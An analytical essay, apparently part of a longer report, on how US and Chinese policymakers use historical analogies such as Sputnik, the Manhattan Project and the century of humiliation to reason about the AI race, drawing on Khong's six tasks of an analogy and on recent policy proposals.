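# Historical analogies in US and Chinese thinking about the AI race

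## Historical analogies and the US–China contest in AI

American and Chinese leaders often reason about artificial intelligence by comparing it with past events. Americans most often cite Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957; the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; and the Cold War. Chinese leaders use different analogies, including the century of humiliation, the Chinese name for the period from the First Opium War (1839) to 1949, when foreign powers defeated and partly controlled the country. They also cite "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme through which China built nuclear weapons and, in 1970, put a satellite into orbit. Writers in both countries also compare AI with the industrial revolutions.

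Different historical comparisons suggest different policies. Someone thinking of Sputnik will want to spend money to catch up. Someone thinking of the later Cold War may want an arms control treaty, and someone thinking of electricity will care more about how many firms use AI models than about who has the best one.

Leaders reasoned by historical analogy long before AI. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) takes its epigraph from a 2018 lecture by Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, who called historical reasoning the "dominant mental methodology of real policymakers." *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian security think tank, reports that political scientists trace such comparisons to study, tradition, memory and experience, and that personal experience and vicarious memory are by far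 the most common sources. Most of the AI comparisons are second-hand. Today's leaders lived through part of the Cold War, but nobody now governing in Washington held office when Sputnik flew, and no living person remembers the Opium Wars. Leaders know these episodes through retellings by schools and institutions, which often make the outcome clear but leave the causes vague.

### The contest as of December 2026

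The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest publicly available AI models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some months behind, though they lead among models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The US government's main means of slowing Chinese AI is its export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the controls in early 2025 by pointing to DeepSeek, which he described as beholden to an authoritarian government that would act with far less restraint if it matched the United States in AI. The remark appears in the July 2025 Axios article *AI's global race in the dark*.

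China published its ambition first. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records that a Chinese government plan of July 2017 aimed for global leadership in AI technology by 2030, along with the milder goal of a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society". In July 2025 the Trump administration issued its AI Action Plan under the heading "Winning the Race", and Trump told an event titled "Winning the AI Race" that America had started the race and was going to win it. The White House's website si.gov, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now carries the same message, that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields, but since September 2026 the administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The site lists faster permits for data centres, exports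 of American technology to allies and AI lessons in schools. These measures cover a whole industry, and the stated prize is similarly broad: whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards.

It is unclear what would count as winning the AI race. People who promote the idea of a race speak of research breakthroughs, setting the technology's standards and reaching superintelligence, and a country could win one of these contests and lose the others. Axios concluded that the competition has no clear prize or finish line. Not all observers accept that both countries are racing. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), holds that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

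"Policymakers" here means officials, legislators, their advisers, and the company heads who advise them. American policymakers are unusually united across party lines in wanting to stay ahead of China in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples. In his farewell address of January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) discusses his remark alongside the Cold War.

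Company heads belong in the group because they supply much of the language. According to Axios, the call to beat China came largely from inside the industry, which had direct access to the White House through Sacks. Company heads also have a commercial interest in the answer, which is a reason to examine their comparisons closely. Their Chinese counterparts are the Communist Party leadership, the ministries, the scholars who brief them, and the heads of firms such as DeepSeek.

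### What a historical analogy is

A historical analogy is an inference that because a present case (the target) resembles a past one (the source) in some respects, it will resemble it in others. The inference runs from a source that people understand well to a target that is new to them, as *Teaching by Analogy* (Gray and Holyoak, 2021) describes for science classrooms. Politicians often can't count on understanding the source, whereas physics teachers usually can.

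The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War* (1992), studied how American leaders used analogies when they decided to fight in Vietnam. Khong writes the inference in a compact form:

AX : BX :: AY : BY

A is the source case and B is the target. Both have some feature X. A also had a feature Y, so the reasoner concludes that B will have Y too. The reasoner takes the first three terms (AX, BX and AY) as known and predicts the fourth, BY.

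A common argument about DeepSeek fits the pattern. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost, and American commentators called it a Sputnik moment. Written out, the argument goes like this:

- **AX:** Sputnik was a rival's first.
- **BX:** DeepSeek's model was a rival's first.
- **AY:** After Sputnik, the United States recovered the lead by public spending.
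- **BY:** So public spending will recover the lead after DeepSeek.

Any of the three "known" terms may be wrong. BX is doubtful, because OpenAI had released a model of the same kind some months before R1, so R1 was at most a first in price and openness. Even if all three terms are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because nothing in the notation connects X with Y. For example, Sputnik was a metal sphere, but no one infers anything about DeepSeek from that.

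An argument from historical analogy relies on an unstated general rule. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* describes this rule as a background hypothesis that links the two sets of properties, and ties the strength of belief in the conclusion to the strength of belief in the hypothesis. Here the rule would be something like "when a rival achieves a technological first, public spending wins back the lead". Someone who gives that rule a one-in-three chance of being true should, on the analogy alone, give the conclusion about the same chance, however vivid the likeness. There may be other good reasons for public spending on AI, but they would be separate arguments.

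The Strategist makes the same point with the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. When Trump proposed in 2025 that Ukraine give up territory for peace with Russia, critics called it another Munich. Anyone who makes this comparison assumes that whatever determined the outcome in 1938 is present again, and that the differences, such as Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons, are unimportant. These assumptions can be defended, but audiences usually hear only the claim that Ukraine is in a Munich-like situation, which is much easier to defend.

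*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes what psychologists call mapping, in which a person pairs each element of the source with one element of the target, according to the role each plays. For Sputnik, the first pairs are easy. China takes the place of the Soviet Union, and the United States keeps its original role. The American answer to Sputnik included a new government agency, NASA, which ran the programme that reached the Moon. Private companies build the leading American models today, which makes the next pairs harder to choose. The policy a reasoner draws from the analogy depends on whether they match OpenAI and its competitors to NASA, to NASA's contractors, or to nothing in the 1957 story.

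Surface similarity is likeness in visible features, such as a communist rival, a surprise, or an alarmed Congress. Structural similarity is likeness in the causal relations that produced the outcome. The prediction BY depends on structural similarity, whether or not the two cases look alike.

### The six tasks of an analogy

Leaders use analogies for more than prediction. Khong lists six tasks that analogies perform for them, which Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016) summarize in *Precedents, Parliaments, and Foreign Policy*. In 1956, after Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser seized the Suez Canal, British prime minister Anthony Eden wrote to President Eisenhower to win American support for military action. His letter, which Mumford (2015) quotes in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, compares Nasser with Hitler and shows how many of these tasks an analogy can perform in a few sentences.

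1. *It defines the situation.* Eden called the seizure "the opening gambit in a planned campaign", as Hitler's early moves had been.
2. *It assesses the stakes.* Nasser meant to expel all Western influence and interests from the Arab countries.
3. *It suggests a policy.* The West should act now.
4. *It predicts the policy's success.* Early action would have stopped Hitler, so it would stop Nasser. Eden left Eisenhower to supply this step.
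5. *It judges the policy's morality.* Most people in Western Europe had "tolerated and excused" Hitler's actions, and to wait would repeat their fault.
6. *It warns of dangers.* One could wait until Nasser had shown his intentions, but that was the argument that had prevailed in 1936, when German troops marched into the Rhineland unopposed.

The first three tasks settle what the problem is and what to do about it, and the last three evaluate the proposed response. Much of the argument therefore depends on the first. If Eisenhower had agreed that the seizure of the canal was an opening move, the other five answers would have followed almost automatically. The fourth answer was the weakest, since nobody in 1936 had tried what Eden wanted to try in 1956. Eisenhower did not accept the comparison, and when Britain and France invaded anyway, he pressed them to withdraw.

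Kaarbo and Kenealy think Khong's list of six tasks is incomplete. They studied the August 2013 vote in which the House of Commons rejected the British government's motion on military action in Syria by 285 to 272. Members of Parliament repeatedly brought up the Iraq war, and most who did talked about how Tony Blair's government had reached its decision in 2002 and 2003, with faulty intelligence and a closed circle of advisers. They drew a lesson about procedure, that the government should allow the UN inspectors more time, vet its intelligence better and make a clear legal case. Kaarbo and Kenealy would therefore add tasks about how to decide to Khong's six, which concern what to decide. The addition is useful for AI because a comparison with the Manhattan Project can imply a view about secrecy and about who should take part in decisions.

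Khong argues that the officials who chose war in Vietnam used analogies for these six tasks in their own reasoning, while sceptics answer that leaders mostly pick an analogy to sell a policy they already favour. The list is useful either way, since a leader selling a policy also has to define the situation and promise success. The sections on single analogies, from Sputnik to the industrial revolutions, use the six tasks to set out the claims in each comparison.

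### Metaphors and frames

"Race" is a metaphor rather than a historical analogy. It describes one kind of thing in terms of another, as does Gentner's example, "time is a commodity". The metaphor implies a track, a finishing line and a single winner, but it doesn't refer to a historical episode. A historical analogy does, which makes it easier to prove wrong. If public spending did not win back the lead after Sputnik, the argument about DeepSeek loses one of its premises. No discovery about running races could undermine the metaphor in the same way. Scholars of foreign policy have mostly studied analogy and metaphor separately, according to *Analogies and Metaphors and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, although both are part of how policymakers think. Politicians combine the two in speeches, as when one calls for a new Sputnik moment to win the AI race.

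A frame is broader than either. It is a way of describing an issue that makes some facts and policies more salient than others, and it need not involve a comparison. For example, people can frame AI as a matter of national security or of consumer protection. Blair and colleagues describe analogies as anchoring the frames through which people interpret current events to well-known past ones. A speaker who mentions Sputnik when calling AI a national security issue adds a story in which that frame turned out to be right.

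The race frame visibly affects policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* blames it for a "deregulation sacrifice" at home, in which legislators give up rules on AI for the sake of speed against China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That is an obvious request within the race frame, where the main drawback of a rule is lost time. Someone who saw AI as a matter of product safety would first ask what harm the rule prevents, and might consider some delay to be its purpose.

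A House Republican told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". The phrase "arms race" can be a frame, an allusion to the Cold War nuclear build-up, or a literal claim that rivals are competing to build up weapons in response to each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not a literal arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, like electricity, rather than a specific weapon system. The same scholars accept that the wider competition could include a real arms race in military applications of AI.

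## Sputnik and the call to catch up

Americans who call a Chinese AI model a "Sputnik moment" are arguing that their country has been complacent. In their account, a leading country assumes it is ahead until a rival publicly does something impressive first, and the shock pushes it to do what it should have been doing anyway. After Sputnik in 1957, the United States put money into research, improved science teaching and created new government agencies, and in 1969 Americans walked on the Moon. People who use the comparison are therefore hopeful as well as alarmed. They think the country has fallen behind but will come out ahead if it responds as it did then.

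### What happened in 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, a 184-pound sphere 23 inches across, on 4 October 1957. It carried no scientific instruments, only a radio transmitter with a battery that lasted three weeks. In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart (2022) reports that Soviet engineers had planned more sophisticated satellites but built this one in a month to beat the Americans into orbit.

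President Eisenhower stayed calm, partly because he had expected something of the kind. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told the National Security Council on 10 October that the launch was no surprise (National Security Council, 1957). A year earlier, intelligence officials had estimated that the Soviets could orbit a satellite at any time after November 1957, so Sputnik was about a month early. Eisenhower also knew that the US Army could have launched a satellite in 1956. He had given the job to a Navy research rocket instead, partly to keep the project looking scientific, and had given long-range missiles priority.

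Sputnik solved a legal problem for Eisenhower. The CIA was secretly developing spy satellites, and nobody had settled whether a country could lawfully send a satellite over another's territory. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, told the National Security Council that Sputnik had passed over practically every nation without a protest.

The military balance had hardly changed either. The Soviets had announced a working intercontinental missile 38 days before Sputnik, but the world's press had paid little attention. In *The President's News Conference* of 9 October, Eisenhower (1957) said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", though he conceded that it proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, "and that is important". In private, Quarles said that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than American officials had thought.

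Accounts differ on how frightened the public was. The National Archives' *Eisenhower Sputnik Conference Memo* describes shock among politicians and average Americans, and cites the physicist Edward Teller's reference to a technological Pearl Harbor. Polls from the time suggest a milder reaction. In a Gallup survey taken a week after the launch, only half of respondents were surprised that the Soviets had been first, and 61 percent expected satellites to serve good purposes. According to Barnhart, historians largely agree that the hysteria was mostly among elites and that Eisenhower's officials overestimated it.

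Some of the elite had political reasons to raise the alarm. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, held long public hearings on the country's preparedness. His aide George Reedy had advised him that the issue, "if properly handled", would badly damage the Republicans. Sputnik's effect was easier to measure abroad. In a 1960 poll in France, 59 percent of respondents expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, and 18 percent expected the United States to.

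On 6 December the first American attempt exploded two seconds after lift-off. A satellite reached orbit in January 1958, and over the following months Washington produced the measures that people now remember:

- **Missiles.** Eisenhower asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up existing programmes. He admitted that two-thirds of it was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need".
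- **ARPA.** The Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, on 7 February 1958. Its leaders had barely a month to prepare their first full budget, and Congress approved the $520 million they asked for.
- **Education.** The *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, approved on 2 September, authorized 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. It also created a programme of student loans.
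- **NASA.** The space agency opened on 1 October 1958 with 8,000 staff and a $100 million budget, both inherited from an older aeronautics agency. By the end of December it had absorbed several military projects and had more than $330 million, according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*.

Kennedy proposed the Moon programme in May 1961, and at its height it took more than 4 percent of the federal budget. By the time he proposed it, the United States had launched more and better satellites than the Soviet Union. The claim that public spending won back a lost lead is therefore true for large rockets, where the Soviets were ahead until the Saturn programme closed the gap, but not for instruments, electronics and guidance, where the United States had not fallen behind.

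### From AlphaGo to Kimi K3

The first AI "Sputnik moment" was China's. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game of Chinese origin. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google China, called the matches China's Sputnik moment in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

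The main evidence that AlphaGo influenced policy is timing, since the Chinese government published its plan for world leadership in AI two months after Ke Jie lost. In addition, two professors who had advised the government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

AlphaGo probably added urgency to a policy that was already under way. China had listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, before either match, and it issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. The Ke Jie match can hardly have started the national strategy that came two months later, because governments seldom write one that quickly. The Obama White House's reports on AI in October 2016 had given Beijing another reason to act.

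AlphaGo also differed from Sputnik in that it was a success for the side already ahead, whereas Sputnik unsettled the country that thought of itself as first. Barnhart expects a leader's achievement to prompt lower-ranked countries to imitate it, which is a different process from a leader defending its rank.

Americans spent years looking for a Sputnik moment of their own. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, said it had arrived. In July 2019 Politico asked whether one was around the corner, and The Intercept published a scathing reply. Barnhart, writing in February 2022, thought it still had not come, because AI breakthroughs were hard for non-experts to see or understand. Its absence might help explain why Washington had not matched Beijing's national programme.

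On 26 January 2025 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was AI's Sputnik moment. The next day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. A loss of that size was easy to understand, even for the many people who could not judge R1 themselves. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told the chamber that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" and a wake-up call. According to the same paper, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated the model as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front.

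Each major Chinese release since then has revived the question of who is winning. On 2 July, Siskind (2026) wrote in *China's Sputnik moment* that today's Sputnik is an AI model trained in China by an adversary that does not share American freedoms, laws or values. Two weeks later, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which immediately took first place on a leaderboard for one kind of coding. Trump adviser David Sacks responded "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed American regulation, according to the news agency report *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026).

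By this point some writers were using a newer comparison, DeepSeek's release. Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, described K3 as reviving doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, and China Daily's *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026) called K3 itself a "moment". Writers who compare K3 with Sputnik can at least draw on how the Sputnik story ended. DeepSeek's release was only eighteen months old and nobody yet knew what it had led to, so the comparison could convey a mood but gave very little basis for prediction.

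### The six tasks

People make several claims at once when they call something a "Sputnik moment", and Khong's six tasks help to separate them. The table compares each claim with what happened after 1957.

| Task | The claim about AI | The record after 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A rival has caught or passed a complacent leader | The Soviets led in large rockets, and the Americans in most other space technology |
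| Assess the stakes | Economic, military and political leadership | Eisenhower saw little new military danger, but opinion abroad did shift |
| Suggest a policy | Fund research and education, and build new institutions | Congress did all of this within a year |
| Predict success | The leader recovers | The United States led in satellites by 1960 and reached the Moon in 1969 |
| Judge the morality | A free country must not let an authoritarian one lead | American officials spoke of their role as leader of the free world |
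| Warn of dangers | A slow response leaves the country second | Eisenhower warned of the opposite danger, a wasteful race |

The comparison is weakest on policy, which is what people usually want from it. The United States responded to Sputnik with public money and public agencies. When K3 appeared, Sacks wanted fewer rules for private companies, and the administration was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. In *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, Thorbecke (2026) used the phrase to describe Silicon Valley's revolt against such restrictions, and argued that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while developers everywhere else went on using the models. None of these proposals looks much like the programme of 1958, and calling something a Sputnik moment conveys urgency without settling what to do about it.

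### Demonstrations, leads and prestige

A demonstration shows that a rival can do one thing, while a strategic lead is an advantage that the rival can use and that others cannot soon match. Sputnik was a demonstration, and so was K3's first place in coding, since the model still trailed its competitors overall. Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledged trailing Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

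Demonstrations can still be informative. Sputnik proved that Soviet rockets were powerful, which was a fair reason to hurry some missile work. Eisenhower reckoned that about a third of the $1.3 billion met a real need. Many politicians went much further and inferred a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. R1 was informative too. DeepSeek trained it on chips that Nvidia had made to a lower specification to comply with US export controls, so its quality showed how much a good team could do with limited hardware, but not that China had taken the lead.

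Barnhart uses prestige to explain why the United States spent so much in response to Sputnik if the satellite changed the military balance so little. A country has prestige when "everyone thinks that everyone thinks" it possesses some admired quality. States in an arms race buy whatever best covers a military weakness, and they can do so in secret. In a prestige race, the achievement has to be visible, hard to copy and easy for a layperson to grasp.

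Barnhart argues that such races follow a pattern in which a country ranked just below the leader achieves something striking in a field on which the leader's reputation rests. The leader holds back at first because matching the feat is expensive and brings little practical benefit, but it overspends once its rank seems to be in real danger.

Eisenhower went through these stages against his own judgment. He first proposed competing in industry, farming and trade, where America was already strong. Then, despite his engineers' warnings, he pressed for a quick Vanguard launch, which led to the explosion in December. Later he backed the Saturn rocket, which was no use as a missile and would cost at least half a billion dollars, because only a big booster would have a "major psychological effect". By the end of his term, prestige was an official aim of American space policy.

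Kennedy was more open about it. He asked Johnson, by then vice-president, for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win". In 1962 he told the head of NASA that weather and communications satellites could wait until the Moon landing was secure, and added "I am not that interested in space". He said he would have settled for a way to desalinate seawater if it had been as dramatic.

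This is a single case, which Barnhart chose because prestige mattered so much in it. Prestige and security are usually mixed, and they are harder to separate in AI than in space. A Moon landing had few practical uses, whereas a better AI model is useful to firms and armies whether or not anyone admires it. Barnhart predicted that an AI Sputnik moment would tempt politicians towards showy national projects. So far the American measures, such as faster permits for data centres, have been less glamorous. Concern for prestige could still lead a government to care more about who is top of a public leaderboard than about security questions such as what Chinese models can do in a cyberattack.

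The Intercept's reply to Politico argues more harshly that people who recall the Cold War as a contest between innovators tend to leave out its main innovation, an arsenal that could destroy the world in minutes. The space programme grew out of the same rocketry, so a country that copied the full response to Sputnik would also be copying the arms build-up.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the comparison can grant nearly all of this and still argue that the response to the exaggerated fear was good for the country. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* credits the young agency with the first satellite of what became a global navigation system, the prototype for today's weather satellites, early work on the Saturn rockets, and university laboratories that helped found materials science. According to a US Senate history page reposted on time.graphics, the number of college students rose from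 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970, and many of them could attend only because of loans under the education act.

Some of the credit given to the American response to Sputnik is too generous. DARPA's list of its own achievements includes the Corona spy satellite, although the CIA was working on reconnaissance satellites before Sputnik flew. College enrolment would have risen in the 1960s without any loans, because the large post-war generation was turning eighteen. The response also had costs. Eisenhower thought a billion dollars would be better spent elsewhere in the Cold War than on manned space flight, and Kennedy complained that the Moon programme had "wrecked our budget".

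Arthur Larson, an Eisenhower aide, made a better case for catching up at the Council meeting of 10 October 1957. He said that the country must not panic over Sputnik, but that if it kept losing to the Soviets, the accumulated damage would be tremendous. He wanted the country to plan to achieve some of the next breakthroughs first, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the Moon, though he admitted he was unsure whether he believed his own argument. Eisenhower answered that he could hardly disagree if the Soviets were going to win every time, but that the United States could not try to outdo them in every field of basic research. Larson's argument applies to AI better than the claim that a single release changes everything, because it depends on a run of results that observers can check.

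The reply is most convincing for the parts of the programme that would have been worthwhile without Sputnik, which include fellowships and long-term research but not a hurried rocket launch. The scare mainly provided the votes for those parts. After the launch Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and the bill's sponsors put "National Defense" in its title. Kennedy said he would gladly have traded space for medical programmes or foreign aid, but Congress would not pay for them. A scare can help pass worse bills just as easily, and in July 2026 politicians could use the same Chinese model to argue for banning foreign AI or for loosening the rules on domestic AI.

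## The Manhattan Project, Two Bombs One Satellite, and the state crash programme

The Manhattan Project had a single aim, the atomic bomb, whereas the American response to Sputnik was broad and paid for student loans as well as rockets. People who want a Manhattan Project for AI think that the contest with China also depends on one capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. They expect whoever has it first to gain a decisive lead, one so large and lasting that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. They therefore want a crash programme, meaning a concentrated, state-led effort, in which the government brings the best researchers together, pays whatever it costs and keeps the work secret.

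People who compare the AI race to the Manhattan Project have an answer for each of Khong's six tasks. They define the situation as a race to something like a weapon, with world leadership at stake. They prescribe a crash programme and expect it to succeed because the first one did. They think it right that a democracy should get there before a dictatorship, and they warn that a slow or leaky effort would let China win. In the project they would be copying, a handful of officials made the decisions and almost everyone else found out after Hiroshima.

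### What the Manhattan Project was

The United States began a full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb in December 1941 and tested one in New Mexico in July 1945, about three and a half years later. The project cost roughly $2 billion at the time and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts its peak spending at about 0.4 percent of GDP, much the same as the Apollo programme's.

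More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories that produced enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer's physicists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent. In AI too, chips and data centres cost far more than researchers do.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, had priority for scarce materials. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work, so he paid for several at once. Private companies did much of the building. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, but the government owned it and was the only customer.

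Groves kept most workers ignorant of what they were making, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Soviet intelligence, however, got the design of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, while the project was still running. The Americans had started the project because they feared a German bomb, but they later found that Germany had not built one.

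### When money can buy speed

Levin and Maas ask when to expect a crash programme to work. They use the term "surface area" for how easily people can divide a problem into parts and work on them all at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into smaller ones, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, that engineers could work on in parallel. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway".

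A government can misjudge whether a technology is close enough for a crash programme to succeed. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative. Levin and Maas say its goal would now be called AGI, but DARPA had only a primitive idea of what that would require. Hardly anyone mentions this programme when calling for a new Manhattan Project. Failed crash programmes don't become well-known analogies, so the familiar examples make the method look more reliable than it is.

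In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that AI had probably not reached the runway. Part of their evidence was that no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. They reasoned that those companies would be investing much more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was close.

Companies have since begun spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts 0.4 percent of American GDP at about $100 billion today, roughly one year's committed investment in Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI. By Levin and Maas's test, AI now looks like a problem on which money buys progress. But they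 had also assumed that only a few of the richest states, and no private funder, could afford an effort on this scale. If companies are already funding the equivalent of several Manhattan Projects a year, supporters of a state programme need to justify it by something other than the need for money.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offered several such reasons in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that brought the idea of an AI Manhattan Project from Silicon Valley to Washington. He sets out his proposal in the chapter *IV. The Project*, predicting that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to vote trillions of dollars for chips and power.

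Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, based on how slowly officials acted before the Manhattan Project. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research. The committee then ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Aschenbrenner expects the same pattern of long neglect followed by sudden mobilisation. He also cites early 2020, when Congress went within weeks from ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP on it.

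His first argument for the Project as a policy is that a spy can copy a model's weights, and he doubts that any private company could keep them from Chinese intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might organise and secure such a programme, alleges that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. Theft matters even more with AI than it did in the 1940s, because the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after Fuchs handed over the design, whereas someone who stole a finished model would need only enough computers to run it. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for preventing theft, though, because Fuchs passed so many of its secrets to the Soviet Union.

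Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He says courts, elections and a military chain of command have restrained the state for centuries, while the labs' own governance arrangements collapsed at their first test. He thinks a government could better decide when to delay a dangerous training run, since competing companies would each be afraid to stop. As part of his case, he also wants a close alliance of democracies, modelled on Churchill and Roosevelt's secret wartime agreement to share nuclear work, and an offer of peaceful benefits to countries that give up their own superintelligence projects. Critics who reason from Cold War deterrence reply that China might sabotage the state project he proposes before it finished.

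These arguments rest on the claim that superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than like the internet. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes this, arguing that AGI might be a kind of "intelligence on tap" that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and equipment. Governments have kept most military technologies secret without taking over the whole industry behind them, and could do the same with AI. The bomb was unusual because a government could keep the hardest step, making the fissile material, to itself.

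The period covered by Aschenbrenner's predictions has not yet ended. He expected officials to start asking about an AGI Manhattan Project in 2026 or 2027, and some asked earlier. As of December 2026, however, the labs are still competitors and Congress has not appropriated the trillions of dollars he predicted.

### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of US economic relations with China. The technology news site MeriTalk reported that the top of its 32 recommendations in November 2024 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority. Tong noted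 in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commissioners stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. Their proposal amounted to a large procurement programme in which private companies would still do the work.

Vice-chair Randall Schriver and commissioner Michael Kuiken were still discussing the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February, but by November the Commission's public priorities had changed. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) marks ten recommendations as the most important. Nine are public, and none of them proposes an AGI programme. The other, on advanced technology competition with China, is in a classified annex, so it may still include the idea.

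In the public part, the commissioners proposed that Chinese customers rent the most advanced American chips through the cloud instead of buying them. They reserved the language of a crash programme for quantum computing, with a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030. In making that recommendation, they presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and probably hiding its best work. American officials had worked from a similar presumption about Germany.

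Schriver and Kuiken now chair and vice-chair the Commission. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from the silicon wafer to the model. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, lists security assessments for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses and a rule requiring exporters of advanced AI chips to China to show that they are not using up capacity Americans need. The summary does not mention a crash programme.

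One reason for the change may be a different idea of what winning the race means. USCC's research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) contrasts AGI with the "general AI" of Chinese policy, which is mainly about productivity. It warns that China could build an advantage from data gathered in its factories even if export controls denied it the best chips. The United States could therefore reach AGI first and still lose the contest over productivity.

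Politicians kept using the comparison. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator and former CIA analyst, told the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2025 that America had won its last race of this kind with the Manhattan Project. She asked for "the same level of ambition now, updated for the modern age", according to The Livingston Post's *Slotkin lays out national security vision focused on middle-class priorities*. Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, wrote that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. A Democrat who wanted industrial policy and a Republican cabinet member could both use the comparison, partly because neither had to specify which features of the original project they wanted to repeat.

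### The Genesis Mission

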